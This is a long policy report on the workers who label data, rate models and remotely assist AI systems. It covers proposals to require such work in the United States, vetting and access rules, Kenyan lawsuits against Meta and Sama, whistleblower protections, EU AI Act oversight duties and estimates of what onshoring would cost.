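### Workers who fake their location

A location rule works only if the company knows where its workers are. AlgorithmWatch found people sharing accounts on rating platforms, probably mostly to get better-paid tasks. But sharing an account gives access to someone the company has never checked, and if data leaks, the company's records would list the wrong person.

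The problem is more serious when a government organises the deception. North Korea has placed thousands of its IT workers in remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping some of them pose as Americans. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 people, reached more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. The FBI has also warned that some North Korean workers stole company data and demanded money to keep it private.

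These workers mostly held IT jobs, and no public case involves one of them rating a chatbot for an AI developer. But remote rating work has many of the same weaknesses, since a company may hire thousands of people without meeting them. An employer who assumes that people working in the United States are safe may also check an applicant who appears to be American less carefully than an honest applicant in Nairobi.

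Impersonation is much harder when staff work in person at an office, whatever country the office is in. Waymo's vendors in the Philippines require assistants to have a badge to enter the operations floor, so they may know more about who is doing the work than a platform whose remote raters all say they live in Ohio.

### Breaches at suppliers of expert raters

Some leaks at companies that supply raters don't involve a disloyal rater. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train and test AI models, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. It linked the breach to LiteLLM, open-source software that attackers had tampered with and that many other companies also used. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

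A supplier like this is an attractive target because it may work for several competing developers. Its files can contain the instructions and examples that each developer uses to improve its models, as well as the raters' identity documents. Scale AI's exposure of client files in 2025 was a different problem, because anyone with the link could open them.

Both suppliers have their headquarters in San Francisco. Moving all their raters to the United States wouldn't have fixed the tampered software or the open files. Preventing such failures requires stricter checks on the suppliers' own systems, and requires developers to give each supplier only what it needs.

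### Rules based on access and country

The United States already has laws that fall between a general location rule and no rule at all, based on what a person can access and which government could pressure them. One is the Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025. As issued, it named six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It limits access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data for people who live in those countries or work for their governments or companies.

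The threshold depends on the type of data. It is more than 100 Americans in a year for human genomes, more than 1,000 people for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, more than 1,000 devices for precise location data, and more than 10,000 people for health and financial data. The rule bans some transactions, such as selling the data through a broker. Companies may hire staff or suppliers from the six countries for other work with the data if the companies meet federal security requirements, which are meant to stop those staff and suppliers from seeing the data in usable form.

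The rule wouldn't have prevented the bribery at Coinbase, because India isn't on the list. The Philippines and Kenya aren't on it either, so the rule doesn't restrict Waymo's centres or Sama's there. It generally doesn't cover people in the United States, whatever their nationality, so it wouldn't have applied to Tesla's labellers. The Roomba case comes closest to being covered, because the gig workers were in Venezuela. But pictures of people at home may not count as biometric identifiers, and the project might have included fewer than 1,000 Americans. The rule is aimed at hostile governments, so it hasn't failed by missing workers who were bored or bribed, but boredom and bribery were the motives in most of the known cases.

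Export controls can apply even when the worker is in the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. If a Kenyan in Texas had to study controlled technical drawings to label images of a weapon, the employer might need a licence, just as it might to send the drawings to Nairobi. A rule based only on the worker's location would treat the two cases differently.

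The separate rules for defence articles are stricter, but under one provision nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. The provision permits certain transfers if the person has a clearance from the host government or the employer screens for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business there. However, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals under these rules.

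Restricting access by nationality can shut out many people who pose no known danger. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so a lasting order could have badly disrupted research.

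A Just Security article proposes that AI companies instead vet people more thoroughly the more damage they could do. The article discusses the companies' own employees, but the same approach could apply to outsourced overseers.

| What the person can reach | Vetting that Just Security proposes | Overseer at this level |
|---|---|---|
| No especially sensitive material | Immigration status and government watchlists | Labeller of ordinary street scenes |
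| Unreleased models, or tests of dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities | Review of foreign travel, contacts and business ties | Expert rater who tests a new model's answers about viruses |
| A model's internal numbers, or the power to disable its safeguards | More rigorous checks, which can include financial vulnerability and continuous review | Probably no outsourced rater |

The proposal also calls for companies to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in a stored file. Companies could also use these logs to catch disloyal Americans, whom a rule about foreigners would not cover.

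Vetting by foreign ties can end up punishing people for their origins. Under an earlier programme, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). David Cattler, who used to run the agency that screens people for US security clearances, told C4ISRNET that automated vetting tools should help human analysts judge context and intent. Regular calls to a mother in Beijing, for example, might be a sign of pressure but are usually ordinary family contact.

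The US government's position has moved towards admitting foreign experts. Graham (2026) reports in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the White House promised in an August 2026 strategy to attract "top-tier global talent" in fields that matter for national security, although it had said in the previous year's National Security Strategy that such talent undercuts American workers.

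Employment law can also make screening harder. When an employer in California hires an outside investigator to check someone's background, that person can request a copy of the report. One specialist in economic espionage told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but a rater who lost work because of a mistaken finding would have little chance to correct it.

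Detailed vetting is also a poor fit for gig work. A company can spend weeks checking an employee who will stay for years, but it is unlikely to do so for someone who may rate answers for two weeks. It would be more realistic to give work involving unreleased models or identifiable footage only to vetted, longer-term staff.

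## Who answers for the work when it crosses borders

Background checks and access limits can make a leak less likely, but if one happens, outsourcing can make it hard to find out who is responsible. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers and Naipanoi Lepapa, a journalist based in Kenya, reported that labellers in Nairobi were watching private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that the footage showed wearers using the toilet and having sex. The labellers worked for Sama, and their labels helped train Meta's AI.

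### From the glasses to the labeller

Suppose the glasses film a woman in Stockholm undressing, and the recording ends up on a screen in Nairobi. She might want compensation, a fine for whoever was careless, or the records of who saw her. Different authorities have jurisdiction over each party that handled the recording.

| Party | Who can sue, inspect or fine it | What they may struggle to get |
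|---|---|---|
| Meta Platforms, Inc., in California | US courts and regulators; Kenyan courts have also accepted claims against it | A Kenyan judge can't send officers to California to collect damages or records |
| Meta's Irish company | European data protection authorities and courts | Testimony from labellers in Nairobi |
| Sama, based in San Francisco, with a Kenyan subsidiary | US courts for the parent; Kenyan courts, labour inspectors and the data protection commissioner for the subsidiary | Meta's internal decisions about which footage to send |
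| The labeller | Sama, which can try to enforce a confidentiality agreement in a Kenyan court | Records, which stay in the companies' systems |

European law probably gives the woman the best chance. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that decides how to use personal data remains responsible when it hires a supplier to handle the data, and its contract must let it audit the supplier. She could complain to the Swedish authority, which would normally pass the case to Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters. Irish officials could demand Meta's contract with Sama and its access logs without sending anyone to Kenya. They could fine Meta up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

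Kenya's data protection commissioner can inspect Sama's office, which Irish officials can't do on their own. But Kenyan law caps the fine at 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. Sama's contract later ended, and HapaKenya (2026) linked this to "mounting legal and regulatory pressures", though no data protection authority appears to have ruled on the footage as of early December 2026.

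In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni (2026) reports that a former labeller, called MAE in court papers, said the material was on servers in Frankfurt. He argued that the companies stored it there to leave workers without recourse. That inference is weak, because European regulators can easily reach servers in Germany. A Kenyan judge, however, would have to order Meta to produce the files and hope that it complied.

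### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan courts have spent more than four years considering whether Meta is responsible for the people its contractors hire. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama, sued both companies in May 2022. His claims include human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). A month later, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

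Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023, Judge Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because it offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from their use. The parties then argued about how to deliver court papers to a company with no registered office in Kenya. In January 2024, 20 months after the lawsuit began, Gakeri allowed Motaung to serve the papers on Meta abroad.

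More than 200 people lost their jobs when Meta decided to close its moderation hub at Sama. About 185 of them sued in March 2023. They alleged that the companies had dismissed them for organising a union and then blacklisted them at Majorel, Meta's next contractor, according to The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024). A judge found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they had reviewed posts in Meta's own software, but that finding has not been tested at trial.

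In June 2023, the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and ordered Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. The two sides agreed to mediation that August, but it failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December, the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

On 20 September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases and ruled that the employment court could hear them. It did not decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone. Perrigo (2024), in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, expected both cases to go to trial in 2025. But the employment court postponed a further ruling in February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such lawsuits. Neither case appears to have reached trial by early December.

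Delay hurts the moderators more than the companies. Many had come from other African countries, and Nothias notes that the closure left them without work permits. A moderator who has to leave Kenya may find it hard to testify there.

A third case concerns the people moderation is supposed to protect. In December 2022, two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta over posts during the war in Tigray. Gunmen had killed Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, after Facebook posts accused him of links to Tigrayan rebels. The petitioners want a $1.6 billion fund for victims and enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures.

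Meta replied that its terms of service required such disputes to go to an American court. The Kenyan High Court disagreed in April 2025. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the court found it had jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. The parties were due back in court on 12 November 2026 to argue over new evidence.

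This reasoning complicates the case for onshoring. Supporters want overseers in the United States so that American authorities can reach them, but having overseers in Nairobi helped an Ethiopian family get a hearing in Kenya. If an American rule had moved their work to Texas before the family sued, the High Court would have lost its main reason for hearing the case. Gakeri's reasoning would still apply, because Meta would still have users and advertising revenue in Kenya.

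Enforcing a win in Nairobi might also require a second lawsuit in California. Courts there generally recognise foreign judgments for damages, but not foreign fines, and Meta could argue again that the Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over it.

### Two bills with the same name

In *Human Capital*, Kinyua (2026), the president of the Data Labelers Association, said that the Business Laws (Amendment) Act 2024 already bars lawsuits against big technology companies in Kenya, and that workers "can only sue" the outsourcing firm. She appears to have confused two bills with the same name.

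President William Ruto signed National Assembly Bill 49 on 11 December 2024. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) lists changes to the law on banks, lenders, product standards and special economic zones, but none to employment law. The outsourcing clause is in Senate Bill 51, which reached its third reading in August 2025 but had not become law by mid-2026, according to the bill tracker of Mzalendo, a parliamentary monitoring group.

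Ruto encouraged the confusion. Two days before he signed the banking bill, he told a town hall meeting that Sama had faced "real trouble" in court, and that "we have changed the law", so nobody would sue outsourcing firms again. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama had taken its problem with the lawsuits to him.

The Senate bill wouldn't do what Ruto promised either, because it would let a moderator sue Sama more easily. As introduced, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Senate of Kenya, 2024) would make an outsourcing firm "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract. The firm could no longer defend itself by arguing that someone else had benefited from the work.

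Perrigo reads the bill as explicitly protecting clients such as Meta from these lawsuits. The introduced text doesn't explicitly bar them, and holding one company responsible doesn't necessarily excuse another. But Meta could argue that Parliament had chosen the outsourcing firm as the only employer. The bill would also require that firm to supply workers' tools even when a "third beneficiary" owns them. This would weaken one of the moderators' best arguments, that they used Meta's software, because a court could treat that as an ordinary feature of outsourcing.

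Kinyua is therefore wrong about the Act and partly right about the bill. Mutemi told Perrigo that the existing cases could continue in any event, because they rest on constitutional rights as well as employment law. That argument would offer less protection to a worker with an ordinary claim for unpaid overtime.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, says Kenya needs such changes to compete for outsourcing jobs. Meta says it did not lobby for them. Tech workers have asked the High Court to stop the bill, and the Senate wants the court to reject their petition as speculative (Wanjiku, 2025, *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*).

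### The end of Meta's contract with Sama

The smart-glasses reports led to a new dispute about who had punished whom. On 16 April 2026, less than two months after they appeared, Sama announced that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs because Meta had ended its contract. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), and that it was following section 40 of the Employment Act, which covers redundancies. WeeTracker reports that workers received six days' notice. Kenyan law allows an employer to pay a month's wages in place of a month's notice, so the short notice alone doesn't prove a breach.

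Many workers believe the companies retaliated. Grace, the labeller who spoke to Arends, said Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the report came out. She also said staff heard that the contract ended because of the report, and that people at Sama had looked for the source of the leak and threatened to "deal with" whoever it was. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment.

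Court documents support part of this account. In a message dated 5 March, Sama told employees not to comment to journalists and to notify a manager if one approached them. Thirty former workers submitted the message with their lawsuit against Meta and Sama. They allege that Sama made them redundant to block their complaints about sexual and violent footage, and they are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million.

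The timing makes coincidence unlikely. A contract equally likely to end at any point in three years would have about a 6% chance of ending in a particular two-month period. But Meta could have reacted to the reports without wanting to punish the people who spoke. It may have wanted to calm customers, or decided that a supplier whose staff described private footage to journalists couldn't keep that footage private. The redundancies also affected far more people than could have spoken to the newspapers.

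If the threats Grace described took place, the workers' evidence of retaliation is therefore stronger against Sama than against Meta. Investigators could learn much more from Meta's notice to Sama and from the messages the companies exchanged in the weeks before it. A court could order both companies to hand these over.

Current redundancy law may not help the workers much. In June 2026, Kenya's employment court ruled that an employer must prove that a job really became unnecessary, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026). But Sama can point out that Meta took the work away. To challenge Meta's reasons, the workers may first have to show that Meta employed them, a question that has delayed the moderators' cases since 2023.

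Mutemi's organisation, the Oversight Lab, responded in November by demanding compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing. It complained that workers have to pursue a contractor for harm they suffer while doing a larger company's work, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

### When nobody knows the employer

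Sama's workers know whom to sue, but Kenyans who label video for Chinese developers often don't know the name of the company they ultimately work for. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya using WhatsApp* summarises a Rest of World investigation into these workers, who have no written contract. Middlemen recruit them through online forms, assign work in WhatsApp groups and pay them through the mobile money service M-Pesa.

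The pay can be as low as 700 shillings ($5.42) for a shift of up to 12 hours, or about 45 cents an hour for a full shift. Each person has to classify 26,000 clips a day, which leaves less than two seconds per clip even over 12 hours without a break. During a trial period, all the members of a team can lose their jobs if the team misses its quota.

Kenyan courts have been expanding the rights of outsourced workers. One court ruled that they may join unions and benefit from workplace collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. These rights are hard to use without a named employer. A court might obtain M-Pesa's records and identify the person who sent the wages, but that person may be a student who knows only the next middleman.

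The same problem affects anyone harmed by the finished system. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian because labellers had too little time. The developer may have no record of who labelled the clips, and an investigator may be unable to trace them through the middlemen. A domestic rule requiring developers to keep such records could help even when the work took place abroad, because the country where the car operates can block its sale there.

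American companies' subcontracting chains can be hard to follow too. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io had to trace hidden networks to find that some led to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. But a formal outsourcing firm leaves contracts, tax records and an office that a court can start from.

### Who can safely report a danger

Labellers may be the only outsiders who see a problem before the public does, and many have signed agreements not to discuss their work. In their lawsuit, the 30 workers are asking the court to declare void an agreement that has no end date. They also filed an exit form that requires them to stay silent for five years after they leave.

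Kenya's Employment Act already bars employers from dismissing someone for bringing a reasonable complaint or legal claim against them. This protection helps a worker who goes to a labour officer more than one who talks to a newspaper, and it doesn't stop a foreign client from ending its contract with the employer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the law voids contracts that would stop them. But it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An early draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators removed them.

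That change probably excludes most raters. Suppose a biologist who rates answers for an outsourcing firm finds that a new model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The developer doesn't employ the biologist, so SB 53 offers no clear protection if the firm withdraws the work, whether the biologist lives in Sacramento or Nairobi.

Another American law, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives contractors a little more protection. It protects individuals from trade-secret claims when they confidentially report a suspected crime or other breach of law to a US official or a lawyer. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or require the company to keep giving the person work.

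The EU's whistleblower directive reaches much further down the contracting chain, covering people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as the self-employed, whatever their nationality. They can report breaches of data protection law and, since August 2026, of the EU's AI Act. A confidentiality agreement can't take these rights away. People who go to the press are protected only in some cases, such as when an official report got no proper response or the public faces imminent danger.

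A labeller's legal protection depends a good deal on where they work. A labeller who saw the glasses footage at an outsourcing firm in Dublin could report it to the Irish regulator and challenge a dismissal in an Irish court. A labeller in Nairobi could send the same report, but an Irish court might have no power over the Kenyan company that then fired them. Moving the job to Dublin would add real protection, but moving it to California would add much less because the laws there cover fewer people.

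### What the EU asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight without regulating where it takes place. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly and stay alert to the temptation to trust it too much;
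- ignore, override or reverse a decision;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

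Neither article mentions the overseer's location, nationality or employer. A German company could have people in Manila check its software's rejections of job applicants, if those people were competent and had the power to reverse the rejections. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Most non-EU developers of high-risk systems will need a representative in the EU who can give regulators the technical documents.

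The word "authority" could matter more to outsourced workers than a location rule. If a company cut reviewers' bonuses each time they disagreed with the software, the reviewers would have authority to overrule it only on paper. A regulator could reasonably treat that as a breach, although no court has yet had to decide this.

But Articles 14 and 26 apply to few of the overseers in Nairobi. They cover people who supervise a high-risk system in use, not those who label its training data, and ordinary chatbots and content moderation tools aren't high-risk. Driverless cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules. Article 10 does require developers of high-risk systems to manage labelling properly, so a regulator could ask a developer how it checked the labels. But the article sets no standard for the labellers' pay, hours or right to object.

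### Whether American soil makes responsibility clearer

Facebook settled with moderators in the United States in less than half the time that moderators in Nairobi, Kenya, have waited for a trial. Selena Scola, who moderated posts in California, sued Facebook in September 2018 over psychological harm. The claim was serious even though she worked for a staffing contractor and not for Facebook itself. Twenty months later, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 current and former moderators in four states, without admitting wrongdoing.

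Many American raters are gig contractors, which puts them in a weaker position than Scola. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade. A labelling company would struggle to argue that labelling is outside its usual business. Scale AI has settled claims that it misclassified workers, and in May 2025 a worker brought a similar claim against Surge AI, another San Francisco company.

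Arbitration clauses can keep these disputes out of court. A worker who accepts one agrees to take any claim to a private arbitrator, often alone. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that employers may generally enforce agreements that rule out collective claims. If a company underpays 5,000 people by $2,000 each, it keeps $10 million, but few lawyers will take a case worth $2,000. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public may never learn what instructions or deadlines the workers had.

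Workers have sometimes used arbitration clauses against companies. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the delivery firm DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, at a cost of roughly $9.5 million in fees alone. State regulators in California can also sue over misclassification even when the workers have agreed to arbitrate. A Kenyan regulator would find it much harder to sue a company in San Francisco.

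Subcontracting can obscure who is responsible even within a single state. California makes client companies share liability for the wages of workers supplied by a labour contractor, but only if the work takes place on the client's premises. The rule could protect a labeller working in Meta's offices, but not one doing the same work from home or at an outsourcing firm's office across the street.

American clients can end a contract too. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, found that Google and the outsourcing firm Cognizant jointly employed a team of YouTube Music contractors in Austin, Texas. The team voted 41 to 0 to unionize, but Google refused to bargain, arguing that it was not their employer. In February 2024, the contract ended and the workers lost their jobs. Google said the contract had expired as planned.

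## What location rules cost, what they miss and what could replace them

Requiring Waymo to move its Philippine jobs to the United States would cost about 50 cents a ride. A similar rule for labelling done in Kenya would make each hour of that work about 11 times as expensive. Both figures are rough, because companies don't publish what they pay their outsourcing firms.

### Two estimates

Both estimates use the same formula:

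extra cost = hours worked × 1.5 × (US hourly wage − hourly wage abroad)

The 1.5 is an assumption that adds half the wage again for payroll taxes, benefits, paid leave and supervision, in both countries.

Staffing about 35 remote assistance posts around the clock takes 5,880 hours a week. Uber's *AV Remote Assistance Specialist*, an advertisement for an office job in Phoenix, offers $25.90 an hour to people who can work nights. The rate seems normal for the area, since Transdev's *Autonomous Vehicle Drivers* (2025) offered at least $23 an hour for work on Waymo's cars there. Waymo's vendors in the Philippines don't publish their wages, so the estimate relies on figures from HireTalent.ph (2026), a recruiter, which says customer-service staff at outsourcing firms there typically earn about $360 to $640 a month. The estimate uses the top of that range, or about $3.70 an hour.

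Suppose a company employs 5,000 full-time labellers in Kenya on Sama's lowest salary of $238 a month, or $1.37 an hour. TechSpot reports that people who helped train ChatGPT often earned as little as $15 an hour. That was also the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of US workers.

| | Remote assistance | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 35 posts around the clock, or about 150 people | 5,000 people |
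| Hours a year | 306,000 | 10.4 million |
| US wage per hour | $25.90 | $15 |
| Wage abroad per hour | $3.70 | $1.37 |
| Extra cost per hour, including the added half | $33.30 | $20.45 |
| Extra cost per year | $10.2 million | $213 million |

For Waymo, this comes to about $196,000 a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so each would cost 49 cents more, or about 2.5% of a $20 fare. Training the new staff would add a one-time cost of about $2 million if it took 60 days, as it does at Motional.

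The extra cost depends more on the American wage than on the Philippine one. Bossjob, a job site, puts pay for experienced call-centre staff in the Philippines as high as 45,000 pesos a month (about $760), and using that figure would lower the extra cost by only 2 cents a ride. Waymo has advertised an emergency-response job in Phoenix at $120,000 to $130,000 a year, and paying every new assistant that much would raise the cost to about $1.24 a ride. That estimate is probably too high, because the emergency team does harder work and is already in the United States.

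An early draft of SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, which would cost far more than a location rule. With 1,000 Americans on duty instead of today's 70 people in two countries, Waymo would pay nearly $16 more per ride.

The labelling estimate is higher mainly because it covers 34 times as many people. Labour is also a much larger share of the cost of a label than of a taxi ride, because the cost of a ride includes the car, electricity and cleaning. With the added half, an hour of labelling would rise from about $2 to $22.50, so a fixed budget would buy about one-eleventh as many labels.

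That loss could easily outweigh an improvement in accuracy. For the same money, American raters who made no random errors would give the developer results no more precise than those from Kenyan raters who got 35% of their ratings backwards. This applies only to random errors, not to a bias that raters share.

A very large company could still afford the move. Meta had more than $160 billion in revenue in 2024, so $213 million would be about 0.13% of it. A start-up that needed the same labels might have to give up the project. Either company could cut the bill to about $135 million by using American gig contractors without benefits, so a rule that covered only location would encourage companies to offer workers worse terms.

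### Who gains and who loses

A location rule for remote assistants would most clearly benefit the roughly 150 Americans who got the jobs. At Uber's rate, each would earn about $54,000 a year. Waymo would pay about $69,000 a year more for each job than it does now, and would have to absorb the cost or pass it on to riders.

About as many people in the Philippines would lose their jobs. Hiru News reports that the country's outsourcing industry earns about $40 billion a year, more than 8% of the economy. Around 70% of the work comes from North America. Waymo's jobs are a tiny part of this, but applying the same principle to all outsourced services would threaten that North American share, about $28 billion a year or nearly 6% of the Philippine economy.

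Riders would probably notice little difference. People who use chatbots and social media could lose more if companies bought fewer labels or hired fewer moderators. Cuts would probably most affect users of languages that few Americans speak, because qualified staff for those languages would be hardest to find.

A company can also comply with a location rule by automating the job. If an assistant answers 60 requests an hour, each answer costs about 9 cents in the Philippines and 65 cents in the United States. Software that costs 30 cents an answer would be more expensive than the Philippine assistant but cheaper than the American one. Under a rule that required American assistants, the company would save money by using the software, and neither country would get the job. Passengers would be worse off only if the software made more or worse mistakes than people do.

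Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" the rate of help requests per mile, and that it would adjust its staffing as the rate kept falling. A rule meant to bring 150 jobs home might therefore secure far fewer in a few years, unless the fleet grows fast enough to offset the decline. Labellers are in a weaker position because AI can already do part of their work, and a location rule would greatly increase the savings from using it.

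### Location rules already in force

American intelligence agencies already pay for labelling by people with security clearances. In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, announced a labelling programme worth up to $708 million over five years. Anyone who labels classified images needs a clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. The agency hasn't published a comparison with foreign labellers, and it can't show them classified images to make one. The restriction exists to protect secrets, so it isn't evidence that Americans label more accurately.

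Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, has a rule more relevant to remote assistance. With few exceptions, it doesn't pay for services performed outside the United States. If a radiologist in India reads an American patient's scan, Medicare won't pay the radiologist or the hospital for it.

The rule didn't keep all the work in the United States. In the 2000s, American hospitals sent night-time scans to companies such as NightHawk Radiology, whose doctors read them during the day in Sydney and Zurich. These doctors gave a preliminary reading, and in the morning a radiologist in the United States gave the final reading, which Medicare could pay for. The hospitals benefited from the time difference but needed two readings.

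Medicare's payment rule was only one obstacle to sending scans abroad. Doctors overseas generally also needed a licence from the patient's state and approval from the hospital, so it is hard to tell how much difference the rule made. Unlike robotaxi regulators, hospitals had a routine check on answers from abroad, because the second reading could reveal how often those answers were wrong.

Britain has not yet adopted a location rule, so there are no effects to measure. In 2023 the Law Commission advised banning remote driving from abroad and said remote driving was in "a legal grey area". As a stopgap, it suggested requiring a safety driver in any vehicle driven from beyond line of sight, unless the government grants an exemption. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, but it doesn't include the ban. The Commission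 still lists the government's decision on its advice as pending.

Germany does have such a rule for remote driving, in force since 1 December 2025. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) requires both the driver and the control station to be in Germany. The driver must be at least 21 and have held a licence from the EU, the wider European Economic Area or Switzerland for three years.

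The driver must also work directly for the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it. A company therefore can't use an outsourcing firm's drivers, even if they work in Berlin. The keeper must train its drivers as well. The German logistics association DSLV objected to the training requirement in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Straßenverkehr-Fernlenkverordnung* (2024), arguing that haulage and car-rental companies generally couldn't set up training centres or employ trainers. The ministry kept the requirement.

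The ordinance's effects aren't known yet. Companies could keep using an older kind of individual permit until the end of 2026. Each vehicle's keeper must commission independent research on road safety, the effects on drivers and whether the rules are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so none is due before December 2028. The ordinance expires in November 2030. The research can't show whether driving from abroad is more dangerous, because all the drivers will be in Germany.

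### Objections under trade law

A foreign government could challenge a location rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised to let foreign companies supply certain services from abroad. Antigua and Barbuda brought a case against American bans on remote gambling, and in 2005 WTO judges found that the bans broke such a promise. To bring a similar case, the Philippines would first have to show that an American promise covered remote assistance. This would be easier if the judges classed remote assistance as a computer service rather than as road transport.

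The United States could reply that the rule was necessary to protect life and health. WTO judges would then consider whether a measure that restricted trade less, such as a limit on latency, could work as well. But a challenge would put little pressure on Washington, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can stall a ruling by appealing.

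A similar dispute could arise within the EU. Germany accepts an Austrian driving licence but not a control station in Salzburg, just across the border. Germany notified the European Commission of the ordinance under a procedure for identifying national technical rules that could obstruct trade. An Austrian company could still argue in court that the location requirement unlawfully restricts its services.

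### Latency limits and tests of skill

The German ordinance also limits delay directly. It adds the time that video takes to reach the driver's screen to the time that a command takes to reach the vehicle's controls. If the total exceeds 200 milliseconds, the driver has to slow down so that the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 200 milliseconds:

adjusted speed = speed × 200 / total delay in milliseconds

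A driver travelling at 50 km/h with a delay of 250 milliseconds must slow to 40 km/h. If Waymo drove its cars remotely, and its latency figures measured the same things, the limit would be about 33 km/h from its American centres and 20 km/h from the Philippines. The rule would slow drivers in both countries in proportion to their actual delay.

A regulator could check the delay by flashing a light in front of the vehicle's camera and timing how long the flash takes to appear on the remote driver's screen. Connection logs would show whether delays were longer at other times. For remote assistance, it would be more useful to limit how often connections fail and to require cars to reject advice that no longer fits the road conditions.

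A latency limit doesn't prevent mistakes by someone who sees the road clearly but judges it wrongly. Task-specific licences would address poor judgement by requiring overseers to pass an exam on the decisions they make at work. For example, an assistant might have to identify active school-bus signals in 50 video clips, and a moderator might have to judge posts in a particular dialect. The regulator could withdraw a licence from someone abroad as easily as from someone at home, and penalise a company that kept using them.

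The regulator would need to run the exam itself or supervise it closely, because a company with vacancies to fill has a reason to pass weak candidates. It would also have to update the questions as the work changed. Germany already lists what remote drivers must be taught, including what causes latency and how to compensate for it, but leaves the teaching to the vehicle's keeper.

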